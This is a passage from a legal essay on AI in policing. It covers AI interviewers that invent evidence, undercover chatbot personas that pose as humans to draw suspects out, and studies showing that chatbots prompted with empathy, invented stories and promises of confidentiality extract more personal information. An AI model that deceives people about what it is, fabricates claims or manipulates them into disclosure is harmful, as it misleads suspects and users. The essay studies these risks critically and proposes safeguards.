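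Healy would treat any confession produced by a deepfake as involuntary, whatever the other circumstances, and other scholars want judges to adopt such a rule. Brickey prefers state legislation, passed before police start using the technology, and would also keep AI out of police interrogations until there are better protections against bias and false confessions. That pause would stop even AI interviewers that don't lie to suspects. But it would also cover software that studies a suspect's face and voice and tells the detective which tactic is likely to work on her, which a ban on false evidence would miss.

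### Stricter rules

In 2021, Illinois and Oregon became the first American states to restrict police lies to minors in custody. Both states presume that a confession following such a lie is involuntary. Prosecutors can overcome that presumption on the balance of probabilities in Illinois, while Oregon requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard. Utah, California and Colorado were among the states that followed over the next two years.

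Adults have less protection. Texas courts can exclude a confession that police obtained by fraudulently altering a document. In 2022, Virginia barred officers from using fake documents on suspects in custody, after an inquiry found that Virginia Beach police had shown suspects forged forensic certificates. A New York bill covering false claims about evidence to suspects of any age did not pass. Connecticut prosecutors successfully opposed a 2014 bill to create a presumption like Kentucky's, arguing that courts should decide case by case.

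English courts can exclude a confession that police obtained with a spoken lie. In *R v Mason* (1987), the police had no direct evidence against a man they suspected of arson. They falsely told him and his solicitor that his fingerprints were on fragments of a bottle that had held flammable liquid. He confessed, and the confession was the only evidence against him at trial. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because the trial judge should have excluded the confession under section 78 of PACE, which lets judges exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair.

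The scope of *Mason* is uncertain. Stone's *Exclusion of Evidence under Section 78* (1995) concluded from later cases that the lie to the solicitor was decisive, because judges had admitted statements that police obtained by tricking only the suspect. On that reading, a lie on the tablet to a shop assistant who has no solicitor might not be enough to exclude a confession. HSE's *Admissibility of confessions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats *Mason* more broadly, as authority that judges are likely to exclude a confession obtained by a trick.

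German law has the clearest rule. Section 136a of the Code of Criminal Procedure forbids questioners to impair a suspect's free will by deception, ill-treatment, exhaustion, drugs or hypnosis. Courts may not use a statement obtained this way, even if the suspect agrees. Judges interpret "deception" narrowly, so an officer may keep quiet about what he knows, but he still may not claim to have evidence that he lacks.

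### When the software invents the evidence

A police force that wanted its AI interviewer to lie would have to write the lie, or permission to lie, into the AI's instructions. Under *Frazier*, a typed false claim that a suspect's colleague had confessed would probably be lawful in most states. A court could at least read the instructions and see exactly what the force had planned, but a single line in them could lead the AI to tell every suspect the same lie.

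A language model can also make false claims that nobody planned. Suppose the case file records that officers have requested the electronic log for the stockroom door. The shop assistant asks what evidence the police have, and the model replies that the log, which nobody has seen, shows her card opening the door at 9.14 on Friday night. Police in Hertfordshire found invented content of this kind when they had software write witness statements. In an interrogation, the suspect would hear it before anyone had checked it.

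American doctrine does not clearly cover this, because it developed around officers who chose to lie. The Florida District Court of Appeal objected to police who "knowingly fabricate" evidence. Illinois defines deception of minors as an officer knowingly communicating false facts, and the failed New York bill also required knowledge. Prosecutors could therefore call the invented log entry an honest mistake.

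But the effect on the suspect is the same whatever anyone intended, as with pressure that nobody ordered. In *Aleman v. Village of Hanover Park* (2011), an officer falsely told a man that doctors had ruled out every cause of a baby's injuries except his shaking the child. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the lies destroyed the information the man needed for a rational choice, since he was not a doctor and could not contradict them. Likewise, the shop assistant cannot contradict a log she has never seen. The invented entry also endangers the file, whatever the intent, because it is now in the transcript, where the next officer, or software that summarises the case, may take it for a fact.

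English law deals better with mistaken false statements about evidence. Section 76 of PACE does not depend on fault, and HSE advises its investigators that judges can exclude evidence under section 78 without finding bad faith. German law has a gap similar to the American one, because courts have generally understood deception as deliberate.

The simplest remedy is to treat a false claim about evidence by a police force's software as a knowing lie by the force. This is stricter than the rule for a detective who misreads a file, but a force that lets a language model discuss evidence knows that such models sometimes invent things. The force can avoid the problem by having the software collect the suspect's account without mentioning evidence. If the software must mention evidence, it should present only items that an officer has checked, in wording the officer has approved. This would also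 prevent accidental bluffs about footage that nobody has watched.

If a false claim still reaches a suspect, the trial judge's order in *Cayward* is a workable remedy. He excluded everything Cayward said after officers first showed him the forged reports or told him about them. A timestamped transcript makes it easy to find when the suspect first encountered the claim. Correcting the claim and continuing the interview would not be enough, because research that Logan cites suggests that a doctored photo can alter people's memories even when they recognise it as fake. Since most defendants plead guilty, the police should have to give the defence the full transcript before any plea, with the false claims marked.

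## Undercover chatbots that talk to suspects

The shop assistant knows the police are questioning her because they handed her the tablet. But software can also pose as a private person online, so that a suspect talks to the police without knowing it. American police forces have begun to buy such software, and the law that applies to it was developed for human undercover officers.

### Overwatch

Overwatch, made by the New York company Massive Blue, is the best-documented undercover chatbot. Public records obtained for 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* show that police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for it. The software looks for potential suspects on social media and talks to them there or by text message, using AI personas with invented life stories. The records list suspected drug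 and human traffickers, "college protesters" and "radicalized" political activists as targets.

One Massive Blue persona, described in Criminal Legal News' *AI Honeypots*, is Jason, a shy 14-year-old whose family comes from Ecuador. Another is a 25-year-old woman from Dearborn, Michigan, who speaks her Yemeni parents' dialect of Arabic. The "radicalized" persona is a lonely, divorced 36-year-old woman who likes baking and activism, according to *AI Big Brother Is Watching and Conversing With You*. Other personas include a pimp, escorts and a recruiter for protests.

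Pinal County, Arizona, signed a $360,000 contract, which the state's Department of Public Safety paid for with a grant for preventing human trafficking. Liberty Nation's *Overwatch AI Personas Go Undercover for Cops Online* reports that the contract covered up to 50 AI personas in three categories of investigation. By the summer of 2024, the product had led to no known arrests, though the sheriff's office mentioned an arson lead. When an elected county supervisor asked how the program worked, the chief deputy replied that the details were "essentially trade secrets". The county released redacted emails to the journalist Koebler, according to their correspondence in *Massive Blue (Pinal County)*. He appealed because the company's first presentations were missing, and the county closed the file when he did not answer a request for specifics.

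Nobody has published evidence that the software works, though a lack of known arrests does not prove that it fails, since police may not disclose its part in a case. In August 2026, the public radio item *AI online personas for cops spark First Amendment issues* (Here & Now, 2026) covered a company offering AI personas to police departments across the country. Cole (2026) reports in *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* that police at the border were still using them in October.

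In the recent arrests that Cole describes in most detail, officers held the conversations themselves. In one, an officer in Livonia, Michigan, opened a dating app account with an AI-generated picture of a teenager called Caleb. A man wrote to Caleb and asked his age. The officer answered 15, and the man, who worked at a high school, drove to meet him. Connecticut police use software that makes an officer look younger on video, as *Conn. Police Use AI to Appear Younger in Online Predator Investigations* (2026) reports. Human officers already do this work on a large scale, so chatbots would mainly add volume. In England and Wales, undercover online units made 1,700 arrests in the year to September 2023, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Undercover officers targeting child abusers online make 1,700 arrests in one year*.

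### Sweetie, the computer-generated child

The idea is older than language models. In 2013 Terre des Hommes, a Dutch children's rights charity, created Sweetie, an animated girl who appeared on webcam as a ten-year-old from the Philippines. Human researchers typed her messages. In about ten weeks some 20,000 people approached her, and the charity gave police the details of 1,000 men from 71 countries who had offered money for sexual acts. An Australian court convicted one of them in 2014. Europol, the EU's police agency, was uneasy about a charity doing detective work.

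The charity then planned a second version in which a chatbot would hold the conversations, and legal scholars in the Netherlands examined whether that would be lawful. One question was whether a man who approaches a program has committed any crime, since there is no child. A Dutch appeal court had acquitted a man in 2013 because the "girl" he tried to meet was an adult officer. In 2019 the Netherlands made it an offence to approach someone who poses as a child under 16, even if the child is virtual. American prosecutors avoid the problem by charging an attempt, as they did in Connecticut. The scholars also raised procedural concerns, because police need legal authority for undercover work and the chatbot must not talk people into crimes.

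### Why a disguised questioner need not give a warning

The leading U.S. case on warnings is the Supreme Court's *Illinois v. Perkins* (1990). Lloyd Perkins was in an Illinois jail on an unrelated charge when police learned that he had boasted to another prisoner about a murder. They placed that prisoner in Perkins's cellblock with an agent, John Parisi, who wore prison clothes and used the name Vito Bianco. The three discussed an escape that might involve killing someone, and Parisi asked Perkins whether he had ever "done" anybody. Perkins, who had not been warned of his rights, described the murder at length.

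The justices let prosecutors use the confession, although Perkins was in jail and Parisi questioned him. They reasoned that *Miranda* guards against coercion, which a court judges from the suspect's point of view. A prisoner who thinks he is talking to another prisoner does not expect punishment for silence or leniency for confessing. The exception does not apply once a suspect knows he is talking to the police. The Michigan suspect knew this by the time he asked, after his arrest, to see the officer who had played Caleb, so the ordinary rules governed any questioning in the jail.

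The reasoning about coercion in *Perkins* also applies to software that successfully poses as a private person. Someone who believes that Jason is a 14-year-old boy feels no official pressure, whether an officer or a program writes Jason's messages. But the majority was considering a man whom Perkins treated as an equal, and software can take on other roles. Justice Marshall, the only dissenter, warned that the ruling would let an officer pose as a priest or as the suspect's own lawyer, since neither has official power over the suspect. Few officers could pose convincingly as a defence lawyer for long, but a language model could do so with many suspects at once.

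The reasoning fits badly when the police or a jail openly supplies the software. Suppose the tablet in the shop assistant's cell offers a "wellbeing companion" that chats with her at night and sends her words to the detectives. She knows it is a program but not that the detectives receive what she says. Prosecutors would cite *Perkins*, because she does not know she is talking to the police. But the Court relied on the suspect having no reason to think that the listener has official power over him. She has good reason to think so, since the tablet belongs to the people who decide when she eats and may influence when she goes home. A court should require the warning here.

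The length of the questioning also matters. Justice Brennan agreed that *Miranda* did not apply but thought Perkins had a substantial claim that the trick violated due process. Confinement makes people eager to confide, he wrote, and the state can have an agent question a prisoner until he confesses. Parisi's questioning took 35 minutes, while a program could be used to gain someone's trust over months.

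The voluntariness test still applies to undercover questioners. In *Arizona v. Fulminante* (1991), an informant posing as an organised-crime figure offered to protect a prisoner from other inmates if he told the truth about a child's murder. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the confession was coerced because a credible threat of violence had prompted it. A chatbot posing as a pimp or gang member could easily make a similar offer.

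Europe is stricter about suspects who have already chosen to stay silent. In *Allan v United Kingdom* (2002), police put an informant in the cell of a murder suspect who had refused to answer their questions, and coached the informant to push for whatever he could get. The European Court of Human Rights held that using the resulting evidence violated the suspect's right to a fair trial, because the informant's persistent questions amounted to interrogation. English judges had already said that officers may not adopt a disguise to get around the codes of practice. The point is less settled in the United States, where Brennan noted that *Perkins* did not decide what happens if the suspect has already claimed his rights.

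### After the charge

American police lose much of this freedom once prosecutors charge a suspect, because the Sixth Amendment then guarantees a lawyer. In *Massiah v. United States* (1964), federal agents persuaded an accomplice of Winston Massiah, who was on bail awaiting trial, to talk with him about the crimes while the agents listened by radio. The Supreme Court excluded what Massiah said, because agents may not "deliberately elicit" incriminating statements from a charged defendant in his lawyer's absence. The rule applies even outside custody, so it also protects a defendant who is chatting online at home. It covers only the charged crime, so police may still ask about others.

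In *United States v. Henry* (1980), the Court applied the rule to Nichols, a paid informant in a jail. Nichols had not questioned Henry about the crime, but he had won his trust and stimulated conversations that led to admissions. According to the dissent in *Kuhlmann v. Wilson*, the Court also gave weight to the facts that Nichols would be paid for information, that Henry did not know Nichols was an informant, and that Henry was in custody.

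In *Kuhlmann v. Wilson* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Police had arrested Wilson over a robbery at a Bronx taxi garage in which the night dispatcher died. They placed him in a cellblock overlooking the garage, in a cell with an informant named Benny Lee. A detective told Lee to ask no questions and to listen for the names of Wilson's accomplices. Wilson first claimed he was innocent, and Lee remarked that his story didn't sound too good. Some days later, after a visit from his brother, Wilson admitted the crime to Lee. The Court allowed the evidence because police break the rule only if they or their informant do something "beyond merely listening" that is meant to obtain admissions.

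A chatbot built to keep a conversation going is much closer to Nichols than to Lee. Lee could stay silent while Wilson looked out of the window, but a persona answers every message, usually in a way that invites another. Massive Blue advertises agents that "infiltrate and engage" criminal networks, which goes beyond listening. The Alameda County District Attorney's *Chapter 50*, a guide for California prosecutors, explains that indirectly stimulating a conversation about the crime counts as elicitation, no matter who arranged the meeting. A judge may also infer elicitation from an incentive that an officer gave the informant. A police force that selects personas by the admissions they collect builds a similar incentive into the software.

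The police could answer that Lee also talked for days, and that his remark about the story was a nudge. They could tell a persona to say nothing about the charged crime and to change the subject if the defendant raises it. That might satisfy the test, and a court could check it more reliably than it could check Lee, because software can record every word, while Lee gave one version of his remark before the trial and a stronger one at it. However, the rule remains uncertain. A justice who dissented when the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Muehleman v. Florida* complained that *Henry* and *Kuhlmann* had left lower courts confused, and a police force that relies on the narrow difference between the two cases risks losing the evidence.

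A persona that contacts strangers may also reach a charged defendant by accident. Prosecutors would say that questioning a defendant isn't deliberate if nobody knew he was one. It is safer to check names against court records before the first message, and to stop if a person mentions a pending case.

### Entrapment and the number of conversations

*AI Big Brother Is Watching and Conversing With You* reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, considers using Overwatch on activists overreach and even entrapment. Overreach is the better word, because entrapment means that the state induced a crime, and an activist whom a persona merely gets talking has not committed one. An entrapment defence matters when the persona proposes something illegal, as a "recruiter for protests" might well do.

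When a defendant claims entrapment, American courts ask whether the police induced the crime and, if so, whether the defendant was already disposed to commit it. The second question usually decides the case. In 1975, a convicted drug seller's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that the lower court had read the Supreme Court's precedents as making predisposition the only basis for the defence. His client said a government informant had supplied the heroin he sold. The lawyer argued that this violated due process, but the Court ruled against his client.

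*Jacobson v. United States* (1992) is the closest precedent for a chatbot that pursues a suspect for months. Government agencies wrote to Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, for 26 months under the names of invented organisations and a false pen pal, until he ordered a magazine of child pornography. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four, because prosecutors had not proved that he was disposed to commit the crime before the government first approached him. Such a campaign took effort in the 1980s, but an AI persona could run one against thousands of people, adjusting its tone to each.

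In the Michigan case, by contrast, the man wrote first and kept going after learning Caleb's supposed age. An officer who gives short, neutral answers lets the suspect make the choice. A persona as agreeable as most chatbots may flatter a hesitant man or tell him it is lonely. Such encouragement weakens the evidence that he was already inclined to commit the crime, even if he is guilty.

Chatbots also make it practical to target people whom the police don't suspect. American constitutional law does not require any suspicion before an undercover agent starts a conversation, but an officer can keep up only a few conversations at a time, which has given police a reason to focus on suspects. If Pinal County's 50 personas each held 100 conversations, they would be talking to 5,000 people. Most would never be charged, so they would never learn what had happened, have a judge review it or be able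 to use the entrapment defence. Some may be victims. *AI Honeypots* points out that a persona hunting traffickers may befriend a trafficked person, or say something dangerous to someone in despair.

English law comes closer to limiting when police may start an undercover conversation. In *R v Looseley* (2001), the House of Lords held that judges should halt a prosecution if the police went beyond offering an unexceptional opportunity to commit the crime, and disapproved of testing people's virtue at random. Police must also authorise each "covert human intelligence source" as necessary and proportionate, but the statute defines a source as a person. A police force could argue that software needs no authorisation, or name the officer who runs it as the source and cover thousands of relationships with one authorisation. Neither would be acceptable. Legislators should require reasonable suspicion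 of the individual, or at least of the users of a particular forum, before a chatbot starts a conversation. This is stricter than the American rule for human officers.

### Whether the software must admit to being a machine

Undercover officers do not have to admit that they are police, even if a suspect asks. Using a chatbot persona that claims to be human adds another lie, which some laws now forbid in other settings.

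Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The article exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, subject to safeguards for other people's rights, but not systems that the public uses to report crimes. A European police force could therefore run a persona like Jason without disclosing that it is a machine, if national law allowed it.

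American state laws on chatbots mainly cover commerce. California's 2019 law forbids bots that hide what they are in order to sell something or influence a vote. Utah's rules cover consumer transactions and licensed professions, and Maine's 2025 law covers trade. An undercover police chatbot sells nothing, so these laws barely apply to it.

Requiring undercover chatbots to admit that they are machines would end most operations at the first message. They should be exempt when investigators have a particular suspect, who would have no right to the truth from a human officer either. When investigators have no particular suspect, losing the operation is acceptable and the exemption should not apply. A chatbot that approaches students because they protest should therefore have to disclose that it is a machine, as an advertiser's bot should.

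The court and the defence should always learn that software wrote the messages. *AI Honeypots* asks whether police will describe a persona as a confidential informant, as a Florida department did to hide its use of a phone-tracking device. A defendant who believes an officer typed Jason's messages will not think to ask for the software's instructions or the full log showing who first mentioned a crime.

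## Whether people tell machines more

Unlike an undercover chatbot, which gets people to talk by hiding what it is, the tablet that police hand to the shop assistant is openly a machine. She may still tell it more than she would tell a detective, and more than she meant to tell the police. If people do this, a warning that is adequate for human questioning may be too weak for software. Experiments show fairly clearly that chatbots draw out more than forms do, largely because they keep asking questions. It is much less certain that they draw out more than human interviewers, and hardly any of the research concerns crimes.

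### Chatbots with instructions to pry

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 online volunteers to one of 12 chatbots, each pairing one of three language models with one of four sets of instructions. The default instructions did not mention personal information. A direct version told the chatbot to ask openly for personal details throughout, and a helpful version told it to deal with the user's request before asking. A reciprocal version also told it to show empathy, share short stories about other people's experiences, avoid judging and promise confidentiality. The volunteers knew they were talking to a chatbot and could raise any subject, but they did not learn the study's real purpose until the end.

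Users told the default chatbots almost nothing about themselves. They disclosed significantly more to each of the other three versions, and the most to the direct and helpful ones, in similar amounts. Users showed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with the direct chatbots and a fifth of those with the helpful ones, and one wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal version. Its users trusted it as much as others trusted the default chatbot, and they found its questions just as relevant and justified.

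The volunteers were also more truthful with the reciprocal chatbot than with the direct or helpful versions. The researchers could check some details against the volunteers' profiles on the recruitment site. Of 40 people found to have given false details, 33 had talked to the direct or helpful versions, four to the reciprocal version and three to the default. An investigator would probably choose the reciprocal chatbot, because a few true answers are more useful than many mixed with inventions. A suspect would also be least likely to guard against it.

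To see how much the conversation itself mattered, the researchers gave another 50 people an optional form, supposedly to personalise a later chat. Only 12 (24%) filled in anything, and four of those gave false information. Among people who talked to the largest model, 39 of 40 disclosed something to the helpful version and 40 of 43 did so to the reciprocal version.

The comparison favors the chatbots. The researchers ran the form group separately and compared it with the two most successful of the 12 chatbots. The form also opened with a choice between providing data and continuing without, while the chatbots simply asked. Three-quarters of the people given that choice declined to provide data, which is useful to anyone designing a waiver. A visible choice at the start probably protects a suspect better than a right she has to remember halfway through a conversation, although she is under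 more pressure to explain herself than someone filling in a form, and most of the innocent participants in the mock-theft experiment waived their rights.

The models were small by today's standards. The largest had 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the other two had about a tenth as many. The largest collected significantly more information than either of the others, even though it irritated some users by asking several questions at once. Current models may well collect more.

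### Machines compared with human interviewers

Zhan and colleagues compared chatbots with each other and with a form, but a police force thinking of replacing a detective needs a comparison with people. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) made one in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigning university students to a typed interview with a human or an AI. Both kinds of interviewer used the same chat window and guide, and the students knew which kind they had. The interviews were about asking for help with their studies. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts.

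The interviews lasted about as long in both groups, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text. Individual answers to the AI were no longer than answers to humans, and if anything a little shorter. Coders found no difference in how specific the answers were, although with only 41 interviews the study could not rule out a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The AI seems to have collected more text because it asked more questions, much as volume gave the AI its advantage in the persuasion experiments.

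Only students in the AI group skipped questions, using the skip button 22 times in total. Refusing a machine may be easier than refusing a person, even one out of sight in the next room. If that holds for suspects, a skip button would help them use the right to silence. The AI also broke down on the first day, repeating its questions and in one interview producing long, unrelated passages. The researchers discarded that day's four AI interviews and fixed the software, but a police force cannot so easily start again with a suspect who has already answered.

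Older experiments also don't show a general preference for machines. Pickard and Roster (2020) assigned 158 students to answer sensitive questions from a faceless computer voice, an animated human-like character or a human interviewer. The students disclosed most to the computer voice, and no more to the animated character than to the human. Pickard and Roster concluded that a human face may be enough to hold people back. If so, the animated guards on the border kiosks may have drawn less out of people than a plain voice would have.

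In 2019 Dutch scientists invited people at a music festival to confess a secret anonymously, by online chat, to a simple chatbot or a scientist posing as a priest. Mother Jones' *All Too Human* (2026) reports that some of the nearly 300 participants described infidelity or sexual abuse. People told the chatbot secrets as intimate as those they told the supposed priests. They trusted the priests more but feared the chatbot's judgement less, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

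Some evidence suggests that people disclose more to humans than to machines. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which 22 adults talked to two chatbots that used the same language. They disclosed more to the one introduced as a person. Guy Laban, who worked on the study, had earlier found that people disclose more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting. The experiment's sample was very small, but a suspect questioned by an AI would also be meeting it for the first time.

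People's stated preferences do little to settle whether they tell machines more. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports that most respondents felt at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human on subjects such as crime, violence and money, but nearly all of that majority were equally comfortable with both. Nobody in its first survey felt more comfortable with the AI, and only six people did in its second.

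### Longer answers and easy agreement

Survey researchers have the largest samples, and they have good reason to care whether answers are true as well as long. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, tested three versions of an online survey on 1,800 American adults for NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The questions covered national problems, the economy, news sources and jobs. One group answered standard questions. A chatbot asked the second group to say more. For the third group, the chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly.

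Asking people to say more made their answers much more specific and better explained. But the chats took about six minutes instead of three, slightly more people gave up at the first question, and those who stayed were a little less satisfied. The extra words seldom seemed to add new ideas.

The third group's results should worry the police more. People accepted 92% to 96% of the categories the chatbot proposed, depending on the question. Human coders who checked a sample of the answers agreed with only 61% to 91% of the chatbot's choices. People also picked "none of the above" less than 5% of the time, while the coders thought it was the right label for 10% to 40% of answers. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, the tendency to say yes to whatever the questioner suggests.

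Police software already relies on this kind of confirmation. The Home Office's 101 system reads back its interpretation of why someone is ringing, and some callers will probably say yes when it is wrong. The same habit is dangerous in an interrogation. If the tablet types, "So you took the phones because you were short of money, is that right?", and the shop assistant answers yes, the confession is in the software's words. She has far more reason to read closely than the people in the NORC survey did, but she is also tired and wants to leave. A court should give her yes little weight unless she has said the same thing in her own words.

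Questions can also change the answers people give. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,243 American adults were asked about immigration and tariffs. Some talked to a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions, and others took a survey with fixed choices or one general open question. On average, people gave the chatbot 0.75 more reasons for their views on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs, and they used more than twice as many words. The chatbot interviews took a median of 14 minutes, compared with 6 for the surveys, and satisfaction barely dropped.

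When the researchers asked about both subjects again later, people who had talked to the chatbot had become slightly more polarised. The shifts were tiny, 0.064 on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs, and the participants were defending opinions rather than recalling events. Still, explaining a position seems to have made people hold it a little more firmly. A tablet that keeps asking the shop assistant why she resents her manager could record more resentment than she felt at the start, and prosecutors might present that as a motive.

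### Why people open up

The oldest explanation is that people fear a machine's judgement less. *Customers Confess to AI What They Would Never Tell Your Team*, an article on the trade site CXM, describes a 2014 University of Southern California experiment in which all participants spoke to the same virtual interviewer. Researchers told some that a human was controlling it and others that it ran by itself. People who thought it was automatic worried less about how they came across, and observers rated them as more honest about their symptoms. Because only the belief differed, the experiment isolates the fear of judgement better than any comparison between a chatbot and a live interviewer can.

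It also seems to contradict the study of 22 adults, in which people told more to a supposed human. The difference may depend on what people are revealing. MIT Sloan, the business school, describes three experiments in which most people preferred a human adviser to a similarly competent AI, but the preference reversed when getting advice meant revealing something embarrassing. People may want a human when they hope for sympathy and a machine when they expect to feel ashamed. Survey evidence is consistent with this. Shibuya (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, analysed answers from 2,400 people and found that those who saw AI as non-human but close to their own way of thinking were much more likely to have confided in it. The survey cannot show whether the confiding or the view of AI came first.

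Reciprocity is a different mechanism, because it depends on the machine seeming to give something back. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller, 2026) found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. According to The Debrief's *AI outperformed humans at emotional connections*, the AI wrote more about its own emotions and experiences, and people revealed more in return. The AI's disclosures were invented, since a language model has no childhood or divorce to describe.

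The experiment with 12 chatbots suggests that a label on the tablet would not be enough protection, because everyone in it knew they were talking to a machine and the effect still appeared. The reciprocal version differed from the helpful one only in its social instructions, yet people trusted it more and lied to it less. It also collected fewer details, so reciprocity seems to have made the answers more truthful but not more detailed. The social instructions were tested together, so nobody can say how much the promise of confidentiality contributed compared with the sympathy. A few users found the stories "inauthentic", but none objected to the supportive tone. A deployer could therefore drop the stories and keep most of the effect.

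The third mechanism is the back-and-forth of conversation. A question in a chat seems to call for a reply, and an answer brings another question. Users of the two most successful chatbots replied to 84% and 88% of the explicit requests for personal information. The form is a poor comparison because it also gave people a way out. The Ohio State experiment is a better one because it randomly assigned people to either one general open question or a chatbot that followed up on their answers. Together with the student interviews, it suggests that much of the extra material comes from persistent questioning, and that a patient human with more time might get it too.

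People may also forget who will read the record, or never have thought about it. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all the chatbot users interviewed said they shared more when the chatbot seemed empathetic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. One described getting "caught up in the conversation", especially by voice, and giving away details by accident. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who chose to confide in an AI thought it more confidential and much less judgmental than a human, while those who preferred a human thought the two equally non-judgmental.

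That belief about confidentiality is often wrong, as Heppner learned when a judge ruled that his exchanges with Claude were not confidential. Researchers can unintentionally make the same mistake more likely. Li, Xiao and Li (2026) found in *Disclose with Care* that oversharing was common when a chatbot interviewed 188 people, and that helping them edit the transcript afterwards removed identifying details.

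No experiment appears to have isolated this last mechanism, though one would be easy to design. Researchers could give two groups of volunteers the same AI interviewer and show one group, throughout the chat, a line naming the person who will read the answers. If that group disclosed much less, the other group had probably forgotten that someone would read their answers. If both groups disclosed equally, something else was making them open up.

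### Volunteers with nothing at stake

People most often told the prying chatbots their age, hobbies and country, and less often mentioned their health or income. Giving an age or a hobby put nobody at risk of prosecution. The volunteers could leave at any time, and many would have put the same facts on a public profile. The students in the interview study received a free lunch. A suspect in a cell has much more to lose and probably thinks harder about each answer.

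As of 2026, no published study appears to have compared what people admit about real crimes to an AI interviewer and to a human one. The closest evidence comes from criminology, where students tend to report more offending when they fill in a questionnaire alone than when an interviewer asks them face to face. They report about as much on paper as on a computer, which suggests that the absence of a person matters more than the software's capabilities. However, those students were answering researchers who had no power to arrest them.

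People may also lie more to machines. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt*, found in four studies that people were more willing to behave unethically towards AI and robots than towards humans, because they expected to feel less guilty. Giving the machine human features reduced the effect. The motive also seems to matter, as people are more willing to lie to software than to a person for money, but less willing to do so to look good.

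If the shop assistant took the missing phones, a denial protects her job and her liberty, and she may find it easier to type than to say to a detective's face. If she was instead in the stockroom on Friday night to meet a married colleague, her alibi is an embarrassing secret, and she might tell it to a tablet sooner than to two officers. Software could therefore be worse than a detective at getting guilty people to confess and better at getting innocent people to explain themselves. This is a guess from studies of consumers, but a police force could test it by adding an embarrassing alibi to a mock-theft experiment.

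### Comfort and misunderstanding

There is no legal problem with people finding it easy to talk. Detectives spend years learning to put suspects at ease, and, as Thomasen argued, courts would probably accept the same from a machine. If the shop assistant knows that detectives will read every word and still prefers the tablet because it doesn't sigh or look disgusted, the police have obtained any extra information legitimately, and she may benefit too if what she says clears her.

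The position is different if she talks because she has gradually forgotten that the police will read her answers. A detective's presence would remind her of the police, but a tablet doesn't. Once she forgets, the warning no longer works, even though she understood it at the start. American law mostly considers whether she understood it then. Under *Berghuis* her answers would still count as a waiver, because forgetting is not coercion.

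The warning should stay on the screen throughout the questioning, in a short fixed form such as "Detectives will read this and a court may hear it." The law should treat this as part of a valid warning whenever software questions someone in custody. It would not stop the conversation itself from drawing people into saying more, which calls for limits on the length of questioning and the number of questions. The police would lose only answers that depended on suspects forgetting the warning, and they are not entitled to those, so they could not fairly object that the line makes suspects less talkative.

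The reciprocal chatbots promised confidentiality, and a model trained to be reassuring could easily tell the shop assistant that this is a safe place to talk. In a police interview, that contradicts the warning that her answers may be used as evidence. In the United States, she would have to argue that it undermined her waiver. In England and Wales, section 78 of PACE, which protects the fairness of the trial, would fit better than section 76, because a confession made after a promise of privacy may well be true. If police software promises privacy, the answers that follow should be inadmissible, even if nobody instructed it to make that promise. The same should apply when the software invents experiences, such as having once been short of money too, because they lead her to confide in someone who does not exist.

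Most people who talk to AI interviewers will never be in custody, so American law does not entitle them to a Miranda warning. Someone reporting a minor assault to Austin's assistant may get caught up in the story and mention that she hit the other woman first. With an officer, she could largely infer who would receive her account from the uniform or the word "police" at the start of the call. Software gives weaker cues, and she may be used to chatbots that help with recipes and homework. Public agencies should therefore have to disclose who will read an AI interview and whether it can lead to a prosecution, even where a human questioner would not have to.

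## Witnesses: questioning without changing the memory

Suppose a cleaner saw someone carry a box out of the stockroom on the Friday night when the phones disappeared. She is a witness, so the police don't have to caution her or find her a lawyer. The limits on how they question her exist mainly to keep her account accurate. If a careless question changes what she remembers, the shop assistant, who won't be in the room to object, may go to prison.

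### How a question changes a memory

People reconstruct an event when they remember it, and details they came across afterwards can get mixed in. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when the question used the word "smashed" than when it used "hit". Milne and May call the effect one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology. They add that witnesses who discuss an event with each other can end up reporting things that only one of them saw.

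The rules for interviewing witnesses follow from this. In England and Wales they are in Achieving Best Evidence, the Ministry of Justice's guidance on interviewing victims and witnesses so that their accounts hold up in court. As in a PEACE interview, the free account comes first, and later questions build on things the witness has already mentioned. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same order for children. The interviewer starts with "Tell me what happened", then asks who, what, when and where. Questions that offer a choice, such as whether it was day or night, are a last resort, and interviewers should avoid suggestive questions altogether.

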